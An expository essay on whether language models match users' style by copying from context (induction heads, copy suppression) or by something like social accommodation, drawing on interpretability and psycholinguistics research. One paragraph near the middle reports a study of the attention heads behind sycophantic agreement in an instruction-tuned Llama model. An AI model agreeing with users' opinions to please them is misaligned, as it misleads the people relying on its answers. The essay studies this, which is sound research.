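# Why language models match their users' style: copying from context or social accommodation

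## Style matching and its two explanations

Style matching is the resemblance between two parties' language in a conversation, whether in word choice, sentence structure, formality or length. Psychologists and linguists have studied it between people for decades, and it also appears when people talk to chatbots built on large language models. The term does not specify a cause. One explanation is that a model continues the text it is given. The other is that it adjusts to the person it addresses, much as people adjust to one another. Which explanation is correct affects how much a user should infer from a chatbot that sounds like them. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, expect users to trust models more when the models match style in a more human-like way, even on tasks where the models are unreliable.

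Suppose someone types "hey quick q, how do i get red wine out of a wool rug?? kinda panicking lol", and the chatbot answers "hey, don't panic lol. to get red wine out of a wool rug, blot it with a dry cloth first". The reply repeats eight consecutive words from the question. Like the question, it also includes "lol" and uses no capital letters.

On the first reading, the model continues the words and casual manner of the message, because casual text is usually followed by more casual text. Even "don't panic", which looks like concern, often follows a statement that someone is panicking. On the second reading, the model has detected that the user is informal and worried, and it replies in a tone meant to calm them and seem friendly. Both readings fit every word of the exchange, so examining it more closely won't show which is correct.

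A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it can draw on at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and its own reply so far. From the context, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context, and repeats. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the context to the position where the model is predicting the next token, so its choice can depend on a particular word many lines back.

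A base model is trained only to predict text. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow requests and behave as assistants. Since a base model has had no training in pleasing or helping anyone, if it still matches style, the assistant training can't be the whole cause.

### Copying tokens and continuing patterns

The copying explanation combines two claims that could be false independently. The first is that models copy tokens, meaning that they raise the probability of a token because it followed the same token earlier in the context. If the user wrote "red wine", for example, "wine" becomes more likely once the reply reaches "red". Some attention heads, known as induction heads, do this. The second is that replies resemble the user's language mainly because they reuse the user's tokens. That claim would be false if the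 resemblance persisted in replies that had no such tokens to reuse.

Pattern continuation is broader than token copying. The model continues regularities of the context, such as syntax, register or length, without needing to reuse its words. The chatbot could have written "no worries, grab a dry towel n press down", which repeats none of the question's significant words but still matches its style. Such a reply would be evidence against token copying but not against pattern continuation.

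Blevins and colleagues favour the broader kind of explanation. They point out that models learn from complete documents, often by a single author, in which each sentence usually resembles the ones before it. For example, a contract that opens in legal English stays in it, so a model trained on enough contracts will continue one in legal English. This remains a hypothesis, because their experiments measured how closely models match a conversation and did not test whether the training documents are the reason.

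In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) had copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, converse with one another under different personas, and found that the two sides' sentence structures grew more alike. They raise the similar possibility that this happens because the model conditions each utterance on the conversation so far and retains far more of its exact wording than a person could.

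Pattern continuation is harder to refute than token copying, but it is still testable. If regularities in the wording cause the matching, the same wording should produce the same degree of matching whoever the reply is for. The explanation no longer makes this prediction if "pattern" can mean anything a model could have learned from text. Training data contains many examples of people softening their language for the frightened and simplifying it for children, and a model could learn those habits too. If pattern continuation includes them, no observation can distinguish it from accommodation.

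### Adjusting to an addressee

Accommodation means adjusting one's language to a particular addressee in a way that serves a social or communicative purpose. This requires some idea of who the addressee is, which psycholinguists call a partner model. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) describe it as a mental representation of the person one is communicating with, including traits such as age, background and command of the language. In one experiment they cite, people describing postcards of New York used only place names if they believed their addressee was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions otherwise.

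Applied to a chatbot, social accommodation means that the model represents something about the user and that the style of its reply depends on that representation. If researchers changed the addressee but kept the wording in the context fixed, and the matching did not change, that would be evidence against this explanation. Kandra and colleagues reject it without testing it, writing that a language model keeps no explicit mental model of how its partner uses language. Their experiment compared generated sentences and did not examine the model's internal representations.

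Accommodation also doesn't always produce a match. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, mention therapists who talk less to get their patients to talk more. They also describe conversations between people of unequal status in which the higher-status speakers slowed down and the lower-status speakers sped up. Both sides thought they were moving closer to the other's way of speaking, but their measured speech rates moved further apart, because the lower-status speakers were adjusting to a stereotype of how important people talk. So whether a chatbot matches its user's style doesn't by itself show whether it is accommodating them.

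### Causes that involve neither

Some resemblance has a duller origin:

- A shared topic: two parties discussing a rug will both say "rug".
- A shared default style: a model's usual manner may happen to be close to the user's.
- An explicit instruction: the developer or the user may have told the model to match.

Researchers can limit the influence of topic by counting function words, such as articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions, which reflect style more than subject matter. But a model's default style can still be mistaken for matching. Blevins and colleagues found that a large Llama base model used few quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", and fell short of the human rate by about as much whether or not the previous speaker had used one. It still seemed to match people closely, because most of the human turns contained no quantifier either. Kandra and colleagues controlled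 for topic and instructions by giving every conversation the same topic and never prompting the model to adapt.

A separate word, convergence, is therefore useful for a measured rise in similarity to a partner above what a stated baseline predicts. Gallois and colleagues instead define convergence as a strategy by which people become more similar to their partner, which implies a purpose that a measurement of similarity can't show.

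### The same dispute about people

The debate is older than language models. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue that people in conversation match each other mostly through priming, the tendency to reuse words or structures they have recently encountered. Understanding an utterance activates mental representations of its words, its syntax and the situation it describes. Speaking draws on the same representations, so people are more likely to reuse what they have just understood. Pickering and Garrod call this process "essentially resource-free and automatic". Keeping track of how the other person sees things takes effort, and on their account speakers do this only when the automatic process fails.

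Pickering and Garrod give an example from a Dutch study by Levelt and Kelter. Speakers tended to answer "Five o'clock" when asked "What time do you close?" and "At five o'clock" when asked "At what time do you close?" Pickering and Garrod remark that the speakers could be repeating a type of phrase or just the word "at". Two decades later, nearly the same question arose about whether language models continue patterns or copy tokens.

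Brennan and Clark saw repeated wording as cooperative. In their view, as Rasenberg, Özyürek and Dingemanse (2020) summarise it in *Alignment in Multimodal Interaction*, two people who have to refer to the same shoe several times settle on calling it a "loafer". They keep to that word with each other but drop it with a new partner who wasn't part of the arrangement. Brennan and Clark called this arrangement a conceptual pact. *When conceptual pacts are broken* points out that the repetition is hard to interpret, because it may come from a pact or merely from the precedent of having linked that object with that word.

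Accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and other social psychologists developed from the 1970s, explains style matching by the relationship between speakers. Gallois and colleagues write that people converge on a partner's speech to seem more similar, and therefore more likeable, or to be easier to understand. The theory predicts that people converge more when they want the other person's approval and the effort looks worth it. It also predicts that speakers who want to stress that they belong to a different group will keep their own style or move away from their partner's.

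Three commentaries criticised the priming account in the same year. Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, objected that it ignores how flexibly people process language for a specific partner. *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) argued for processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully conscious or deliberate. *Interactive alignment* (2004) proposed that ordinary memory retrieval could produce the same results as priming. Pickering and Garrod defended automaticity and a minimal role for modelling the other person in their reply, *The interactive-alignment model*.

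An automatic account of style matching can explain some effects of the partner. In one experiment that Pickering and Garrod discuss, two speakers took turns describing cards to a third person, so that each heard the other but neither spoke to the other. They still picked up each other's syntax, though less than pairs in direct conversation did. Pickering and Garrod explain this apparent sensitivity to one's role in the exchange without assuming that speakers model their partner's mind. On their account, someone who may have to answer at any moment keeps their speech production more active, so priming has more effect.

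Rasenberg and colleagues treat the priming and cooperative views as two ends of a continuum, stress that both can be true, and identify where their predictions differ. Both views predict that repetition declines over time, priming because activation fades and the cooperative view because conversations move on to new topics. Position in the conversation distinguishes them better. If two pairs of turns are equally far apart in time, priming predicts equal repetition in both, whereas the cooperative view predicts more where one speaker is sorting out a misunderstanding. For example, a listener who hears "person putting a shoe on" and answers "Putting a shoe on?" is repeating the words to query them. The views differ most sharply on meaning. Cooperative accounts predict that people repeat a word when both are using it to refer to the same thing, while priming doesn't depend on that shared meaning.

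### Mechanism and function

Part of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is which computation produces the match, and the second is what the match responds to and what purpose it serves. Priming answers the first and accommodation theory largely answers the second, so both can be right about the same conversation. Pickering and Garrod themselves suggest that a major reason priming exists is to help people align, which gives an automatic mechanism a communicative purpose. On the accommodation side, Gallois and colleagues allow that the choices behind accommodation may be nonconscious. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, group style matching, mimicry and interactive alignment under accommodation for convenience, and expressly leave aside which mechanisms underlie them.

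In language models, how style matching works is also a separate question from why it develops. Developers often tune assistants on human judgements of which reply is better. If the judges happened to like replies that sounded like the request, tuning could strengthen the attention heads that copy tokens. The model would then match style by copying, and would do so because people liked the result. The reverse is also possible. A base model might estimate a speaker's age or region because the estimate helps it predict the next line of a transcript. It would then be using something like a partner model without a social purpose.

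Finding a copying head at work would therefore not refute accommodation. Evidence that replies vary with the user would also not identify the computation that makes them vary. Blevins and colleagues argue that human accommodation fosters social and communicative goals and that language models have no such psychological goals when they generate text. This is a serious objection if accommodation requires the model to have its own goals, though it rests on a view of what models are, not on the paper's measurements. The objection does not rule out the more modest functional claim that matching responds to who the user is and that training favoured it for its effect on users. Experiments can test the first part without examining the model's internals, but the second part also requires evidence about how developers trained the model.

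## The case for copying

Researchers have found components inside language models that repeat earlier text without using any information about who wrote it or who will read the reply. An explanation of style matching based on this copying doesn't have to assume that a model represents its user.

### An induction head at work

The reply about the wool rug repeated the phrase "get red wine out of a wool rug" word for word from the question. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to copy a phrase like that.

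For each token in its context, a model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. At each position, an attention head scores the other positions it can draw on, divides its attention among them according to the scores, and brings back information from the ones it attends to. If each word of the question is one token, the copying goes as follows:

1. As the model processes the question, a previous-token head attends one position back from every token. At "wine" it adds a record that the token before was "red", and at "out" it adds a record of "wine".
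2. The reply reaches "red". In a later layer, an induction head compares "red" with those records and attends to the position whose record matches, which is "wine".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "wine", the score that the model converts into a probability, so "wine" becomes a likelier next token.

After the model has picked "wine", the same steps lead to "out", then to "of", and so on to the end of the phrase.

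*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the second step prefix matching and the third copying, and counts a head as an induction head only if it does both. The head uses separate weights for each step. The query-key circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to. One layer of attention can't do all of this, because the vector for "wine" starts out with no information about "red". A first layer has to add that information before a second can match on it, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

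The circuit applies a rule and does not store particular word pairs. To check this, researchers give models a sequence of random tokens twice over, where knowledge of English is no help. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the prefix-matching score of a head as

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where *s* is the length of the random sequence and *A* is the share of attention that the first position pays to the second. Position *s* + *i* holds the repeat of token *i*, and position *i* + 1 holds whatever followed it the first time. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98, against about 0.01 for a random head. Because the rule works for any tokens, it also covers a user's misspellings, nicknames and invented names.

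Ordinary prose is full of partial matches, since a word like "a" may already have been followed by a dozen different words. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that in a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), nearly every head that responded strongly to one matching token responded more strongly when more tokens matched. If "out of a wool" appeared earlier in the text, "out of a" should therefore promote "wool" more than "a" alone would.

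### What the 2022 evidence established

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, not just the copying of repeated phrases. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text, and measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th token with its loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

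Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the gap in loss between an earlier and a later position in the text grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the correct token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as a copying mechanism should, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

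The strongest evidence is causal and comes from small models made only of attention layers, where disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. Small models that also had feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, lost in-context learning too, but Olsson and colleagues were less sure that the heads accounted for most of it. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models gained an ability they had lacked.

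The researchers did not disable heads in their largest models, so the case there rested on timing, analogy with the small models, and examples of individual heads. One induction head in a 40-layer model also attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. The researchers acknowledged that the timing could instead reflect models learning to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one result.

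Later experiments add causal evidence that induction heads support copying, but they also show that other components contribute. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced the accuracy of their predictions of artificial token sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, and disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the feed-forward block in the same layer as the best induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head.

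Learning a task from a few examples seems to depend more on components other than induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) traces it mainly to function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-example tasks more, while removing induction heads hurt the prediction of later tokens more, and that damage grew with position in the text. So the broad hypothesis of 2022 has not held up well, but the copying explanation requires only that induction heads help models predict long texts, which contain a lot of repetition, and they do.

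### Copying words and copying meanings

An induction head of this kind copies a phrase one token at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* whether models can also copy a whole word at once. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts containing a run of random tokens, then a word such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then the same random run again. A model that copies should produce "waxwing" next. In a second version, they changed the first half so that the model had nothing to copy. They then transplanted the output of one attention head at a time from the first version into the second, at the last token of the repeated run, and checked whether "ax" became more probable. Since "ax" is the token after next, a head that promotes it is probably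 carrying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

The two rankings had little overlap. The heads also attended to different places, with token heads attending to the next token and concept heads to the end of the next word. Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their output with an average. In Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, the results were:

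| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Still works | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |

A model can copy English words by either route, so it can still copy them when one is disabled. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but disabling token heads gave less clear results in the fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

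With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat a literary sentence exactly and paraphrased it. It kept the "opalescent light" and the "fiery orb" but rearranged the clauses and dropped "not without pleasure". Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line.

This limits what concept induction can explain. It can account for a reply that stays on the subject of the rug in its own words, but a reply can share a question's meaning without matching its style. The two paraphrases kept the meaning and lost some of the style. Of the two routes, only the token route carries wording over.

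Another result in the study is more suggestive about style. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the output of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. When they transplanted the output of concept heads between translation prompts, the model gave a different word in the same language. So in these models, some heads influence what the model says and others influence which language it uses. Something similar might hold for casual or formal style, but the study tested only languages.

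### Heads that suppress copying

A model would predict poorly if it constantly repeated its context. Given "All's fair in love and", some early parts of a model predict "love" again, although the saying ends in "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes how one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, corrects this. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, the head attends to where that token appeared and lowers its logit. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

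Suppression seems to develop after copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested the Pythia models throughout training on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attention heads that copied the repeated name were already active by then, but the main suppressing head of the finished model still had almost no effect. Transplanting the finished version of that head into the early model produced 35 to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size.

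A trained model's tendency to repeat its user therefore depends on the balance between components that make tokens already in the context more likely and components that make them less likely. Training sets that balance according to how often repetition correctly predicts the next token.

### From repeated tokens to style

Induction heads most directly explain shared names, technical terms and stock phrases. They explain the "lol" in the rug exchange less well. The user wrote "panicking lol" and the chatbot wrote "don't panic lol", so an exact match on the word before "lol" would fail.

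A looser effect could fill this gap. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that a token becomes more likely simply because it has already appeared, whatever came before it. Putting a single random word such as "Promotion" before an unrelated question made the model more likely to answer "Promotion". Tokens that started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could become 10 to 100 times as likely. The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, one of them instruction-tuned, and disabling 3 to 10% of the attention heads largely removed it.

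Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. Linguists use "entrainment" for conversation partners who settle on the same words, but Niu and colleagues say they intend no link to human psychology. The effect differs from strict token copying because the preceding token need not have appeared earlier in the context, but it doesn't depend on who the user is either. Its strength does depend on meaning, since false statements in the context had more influence than true ones. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found a similar effect for whole sentences in 26 models, and it was weaker in larger models.

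Much of the resemblance in the rug exchange doesn't come from repeated words. "Blot it with a dry cloth first" shares only "a" with the question, but in the original reply it was just as short and had no capital letter. A model has to continue a pattern to match length, syntax and register, and base model training rewards this.

A language model can continue a writer's style without reusing the writer's words and without any aim beyond predicting the text. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half the documents in a training set are casual and half are formal, and that casual writers start 80% of their sentences with a lowercase letter while formal writers start 2% that way. Without any context, the best estimate that the next sentence will start with a lowercase letter is 41%. After one sentence that does, the probability that the document is casual rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02), or about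 98%, and the estimate for the next sentence rises to about 78%. A model that makes this adjustment has a lower loss on such documents than one that doesn't.

The training-objective hypothesis of Blevins and colleagues explains style matching without a social goal. They connect it with other kinds of consistency in model output, such as the reuse of sentence structures and the influence of irrelevant associations in the prompt. If the hypothesis is right, models should match too closely, because they carry habits from single-author documents into dialogue, and single authors resemble themselves more than two people in conversation resemble each other. Blevins and colleagues found that models, especially base models, often matched the previous speaker more closely than people had. This fits the hypothesis, although training on human approval might also produce excessive matching in instruction-tuned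 models.

There is more direct evidence that training data shapes copying. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), Aoyama and Wilcox showed that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. Copying is also useful for many predictions. Şahin and colleagues calculated that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data by finding an earlier occurrence of the same two-token sequence. Models will use another mechanism for copying if they have one. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a separate copying component formed 4 induction heads in the rest of the network on one test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

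Şahin and colleagues then removed that reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the copyable tokens left out of the loss, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. In a comparison made early in training, leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying. Yet the model did nearly as well as the ordinary one on 34 tasks that involve working out an answer rather than copying it, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". It averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure the answer didn't appear among the examples, it did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

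The experiment tested facts, translation and word forms, so it did not directly test tone or formality. It shows that a model can learn to continue abstract patterns while its ability to copy tokens is weak. Under the copying explanation, it is therefore plausible that register and syntax carry over without shared words. But pattern continuation then needs its own evidence, because evidence about induction heads does not support it.

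### What the view predicts

If copying and pattern continuation cause style matching, features that appear often in the context should influence the reply more than features that appear once. Repetition has a similar effect in the loops that models sometimes fall into. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on reading text from images, cites work by Holtzman and colleagues in which a repeated phrase became more probable with each occurrence. By the same reasoning, a model should write "lol" more often to a user who ends every message with it than to one who writes it once.

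Recent text should also have more influence than older text. The induction rule itself does not depend on distance, but in most documents the last paragraph predicts the next sentence better than the first page does. Blevins and colleagues saw such an effect in proper nouns, where the models' overlap with earlier turns rose sharply for the turn just before the reply. This prediction does little to distinguish copying from social accommodation, because a cooperative speaker also has more reason to take up what the other person has just said.

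A more distinctive prediction of the copying view is that a text's effect on the model's style doesn't depend on who wrote it. Suppose a user writes "can u tell me what this means" and pastes in two pages of a lease. If the model copies from context, the lease should pull its reply towards formal English, because nearly all the text in the context is legal prose. If the model is adjusting to its user, the lease should matter much less than the casual message. The copying view also predicts that the developer's instructions and the model's own earlier replies will affect its style as much as the user's messages do, given equal length, position and regularity.

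One finding complicates this prediction. Blevins and colleagues had models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues, and on most measures the models' first reply was closer to that speaker's earlier turns than to the other speaker's. The models evidently distinguished between the speakers. A copying account can explain this, because the prompts labelled each turn, and a model can copy the pattern that turns with the same label resemble each other. The account must then make the narrower prediction that labels can affect the reply by showing which turns belong together, but that facts about the person behind a label should have no further effect.

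The copying view also rules out deliberate divergence. People sometimes move away from a partner's style to mark a difference between them, but the copying mechanism could not produce that behavior. A model may still sound unlike its user because its default style is strong, other text in the context outweighs the user's, or suppressing heads have made a repeated word less likely. The suppressing head in GPT-2 Small responds to the model's own prediction of a repeated token, so a reply that avoids the user's word is not in itself a sign of social distance. Evidence against the copying view would have to show that models move away from a user's style because of who the user is, even when the user's wording stays the same.

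### Whether "copying" explains too much

One objection to the copying explanation is that it could account for any reply. It attributes matches in phrasing, lowercase letters, sentence length and tone to the model continuing patterns in the user's message, but it could also attribute a mismatch to the model continuing some other pattern.

The objection is fair whenever someone names the pattern only after seeing the reply, but it has less force if we judge the two parts of the view separately. Token copying is a specific claim that could be proved wrong, and causal evidence supports it. Pattern continuation is less specific and has weaker evidence: an argument about what training rewards, and an experiment on tasks that have little to do with style. It can be tested only if its defenders name a regularity in the wording before they see the reply.

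At least one way models adapt to users already falls outside the narrow claim. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the attention heads that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to agree with a user's stated opinion. None of the ten heads most responsible for the agreement was among the seven, out of the model's 1,024, that met both criteria for an induction head. Agreeing with someone is different from sounding like them, but copying would be a natural first guess for agreement too, since the user's message names the answer the model then gives.

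## The case for accommodation

The strongest version of the social explanation is the functional claim that matching responds to who the user is and that training favoured it for its effect on users. This claim doesn't require a chatbot to like its users, want their approval or know that it is adjusting to them, because a trait can serve a purpose its owner does not intend. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) cites research suggesting that chameleons may have evolved their colour changes for social signalling. If so, the changes serve a social function whether or not the animal intends them to.

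Wu and Cai describe human accommodation without mentioning feelings. In their model, a speaker chooses an utterance by weighing how well the partner will recover the message against the effort of saying it. The calculation represents the partner with three quantities: what messages and forms to expect from them, how reliably their words and meanings correspond, and how much they know. A program could in principle carry out the same calculation.

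In the bachelor's thesis *Assessing Communicative Accommodation in the Context of Large Language Models*, Neuperti goes further and proposes judging chatbots by behaviour alone, arguing that effective accommodation has the same outcomes however a system implements it. This criterion is too generous, because a reply that blindly copies the user's phrase may please the user as much as one adjusted to them. A good outcome on one occasion therefore doesn't show that the reply was adjusted to the user.

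### Converging, diverging and misjudging

In accommodation theory, a speaker can converge on a partner's style, diverge from it or keep their own, and can do two of these in one reply. If a pupil says "I goed there", a teacher may answer "you went there, did you?", which converges on the pupil's simple sentences but diverges from the pupil's grammar.

Speakers can also misjudge how much to adjust. Overaccommodation means adjusting more than the addressee needs or wants, as when a nurse uses baby talk with a mentally sharp 80-year-old patient. Underaccommodation means adjusting too little, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient in jargon. Both depend on the addressee, so the same reply can overaccommodate one person and be about right for another. A chatbot that answers a single "lol" with a paragraph of slang would match its user's style closely but might still annoy them.

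This range makes the theory realistic, but it also lets accommodation explain any reply, just as pattern continuation can. Convergence can be read as a wish for approval, divergence as a wish for distance, and too much of either as a misjudgement. The effect of status is disputed too. The usual prediction is that people with less power match more, but *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) mentions competing theories that predict the reverse, because people of high status want others to understand them. Anyone who claims that a chatbot accommodates therefore has to name the purpose, and the adjustment that would serve it, before looking at the replies.

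### What a chatbot would have to do

Four tests follow from the theory:

- Matching follows the addressee. Two users send the same question about a medicine, but one is a pharmacist and the other is twelve years old. A chatbot that accommodates should take up more of the question's technical wording for the pharmacist.
- Matching varies with status or purpose. A user who has to follow repair instructions benefits from hearing their own names for the parts. A user who wants a letter to their landlord doesn't benefit from a letter in the style of their text messages.
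- The chatbot diverges where that serves the purpose. An abusive message should get a calm answer, and a learner of English who asks for practice should get correct sentences.
- Matching is selective about features. The chatbot might adopt a user's name for an object and their level of formality, but leave out their typing errors.

Selectivity is weak evidence of accommodation, because a model that only copies is also selective. Some attention heads promote repeated tokens and others suppress them. Apparent divergence may only reflect a default style, since most assistants are calm and grammatical with everyone. The addressee test is the most informative of these tests if researchers keep the wording to be matched constant and change only the reader. If a chatbot's style then shifted in a direction predicted from a stated purpose, token copying couldn't explain the shift.

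### Matching and power

People meet several of these tests. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues examined 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and Justices in 204 US Supreme Court cases. For each of eight classes of function words, including articles, conjunctions and quantifiers, they measured how much more likely a speaker was to use the class when the other person had just done so, compared with the speaker's usual rate in replies to the same people. They call this difference coordination. Because it is measured against the speaker's usual rate, a lawyer who always uses many articles does not score higher for that habit.

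Wikipedia's community elects some editors as administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors. As the researchers expected, editors coordinated more towards administrators than towards ordinary editors. But administrators also coordinated more towards others than ordinary editors did, which contradicted the prediction that powerful people coordinate less.

The elections helped to explain this. Future administrators already coordinated more than other editors before they gained any power, and during the election discussions the eventual winners coordinated more than the losers. Once elected, the winners coordinated less than before, while other editors coordinated more towards them. Candidates who lost coordinated more afterwards. The change was sharpest in the second month after an election, which the researchers take as a sign that everyone needed time to get used to the new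 status.

The effect of status was simpler in the court transcripts. Lawyers coordinated more towards Justices than Justices did towards lawyers, and more towards the Chief Justice than towards the other Justices. They also coordinated more towards Justices who later voted against their side. Rank alone can't explain this last difference, because all the Justices outrank the lawyers. The researchers attribute it to dependence, since a lawyer most needs to win over the Justices who lean the other way. Those Justices coordinated less towards the lawyer than favourable Justices did.

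Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also checked whether people were just repeating phrases. In the Wikipedia data on conjunctions, only 3.5% of exchanges repeated a two-word sequence containing a conjunction, and 0.7% repeated a three-word sequence. The difference between administrators and other editors remained when they left those exchanges out. This rules out phrase copying as the main cause, though a reply that repeats only the word "but" would have stayed in the data.

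Nobody assigned power at random in these settings, and power changes what people talk about. New administrators may take on different disputes, and a hostile Justice may ask different questions from a friendly one. Comparing the same editors before and after their election comes closest to isolating the effect of status. It also sets a demanding standard for chatbots, which would have to change how closely they match the user when the relationship changes, not just resemble the user.

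### When people think their partner is a computer

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments that varied what people believed about a partner while keeping the partner's words constant. Participants took turns with the partner at naming pictures and picking out the pictures the partner named. Some thought the partner was a person and others thought it was a computer, but the responses always came from a script. Participants tended to repeat the partner's words in both conditions. They did so more when they thought the partner was a computer, and more with a computer that the researchers had presented as less capable.

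An earlier experiment by the same group, described in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010), gives an idea of the size of the effect. Participants first named an object twice by its ordinary name, such as "bench", and each time saw that their partner had picked the right picture. The partner then called the same object by an unusual but acceptable name, such as "seat". When participants next named it, they switched to the partner's word 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer and 15% if they thought it was a person. If priming from the word on the screen were the only cause, the two figures should have been about the same.

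The direction of this difference suggests that people match partly to be understood. Branigan and colleagues separate three possible reasons for matching: priming, the wish to be understood, and the wish to be liked or polite. People have no obvious reason to be more polite to a computer than to a person, but they may doubt whether it knows a second word for a bench. In another of the group's experiments, a start-up screen introduced the program either as a "Basic version" with a copyright date of 1987 or as an advanced professional edition. Participants reused the basic program's words more, although both programs behaved identically and made no mistakes. Wu and Cai cite a similar result for human partners, in which speakers reused the expressions of children and non-native adults more than those of native adults.

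The best-controlled evidence of human accommodation concerns being understood more than being liked. One could argue that chatbots also accommodate users in order to be understood. A model that reuses a user's term for a bicycle part may be choosing it because that user is sure to understand it, not necessarily to be friendly.

Affiliation also seems to matter. Tobar Henríquez (2020), in *Mechanisms of Variation in Language Use*, tested whether ostracised people match more, on the theory that exclusion makes people try to regain acceptance. In two experiments, ostracised participants were more likely to adopt a partner's less common word, such as "brolly" for "umbrella". But they did so as much with a new partner as with one who had ostracised them. Their matching had a social cause but wasn't aimed at a particular person, so it would fail a strict version of the addressee test. A chatbot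 that matched all its users equally could likewise do so because of the social effects of matching. Observers couldn't tell this from its replies and would need evidence about its training.

*Let's Talk about Dialogue*, however, found no effect of beliefs about the partner. People in spoken interactions matched the sentence structure and word choice of computers and humans to the same degree. A robotic voice made no difference either, although listeners had rated it as less competent than a more human-sounding one. The paper attributes these results to priming, but they conflict with the 2011 experiments, which found an effect of beliefs in both speech and text.

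Both causes can operate in the same conversation. In another experiment by Branigan's group, participants read descriptions such as "the chef handing the swimmer the jug" and then described a picture of their own. They reused the sentence structure equally often for supposed humans and supposed computers when their picture called for a different verb, but more often for computers when it called for the same verb. Branigan and colleagues attribute this to automatic priming in both conditions, plus an effect of beliefs when the verb was the same. Style matching in chatbots could likewise have a part that stays constant across users, which copying would be enough to explain, and a part that depends on who the user is.

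### Film characters who match each other

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee asked whether people still coordinate when they have nothing to gain from it. In a film script, the characters would benefit from each other's approval, but a screenwriter writes their lines. If speakers coordinate only to gain approval or understanding for themselves, invented dialogue might not contain coordination.

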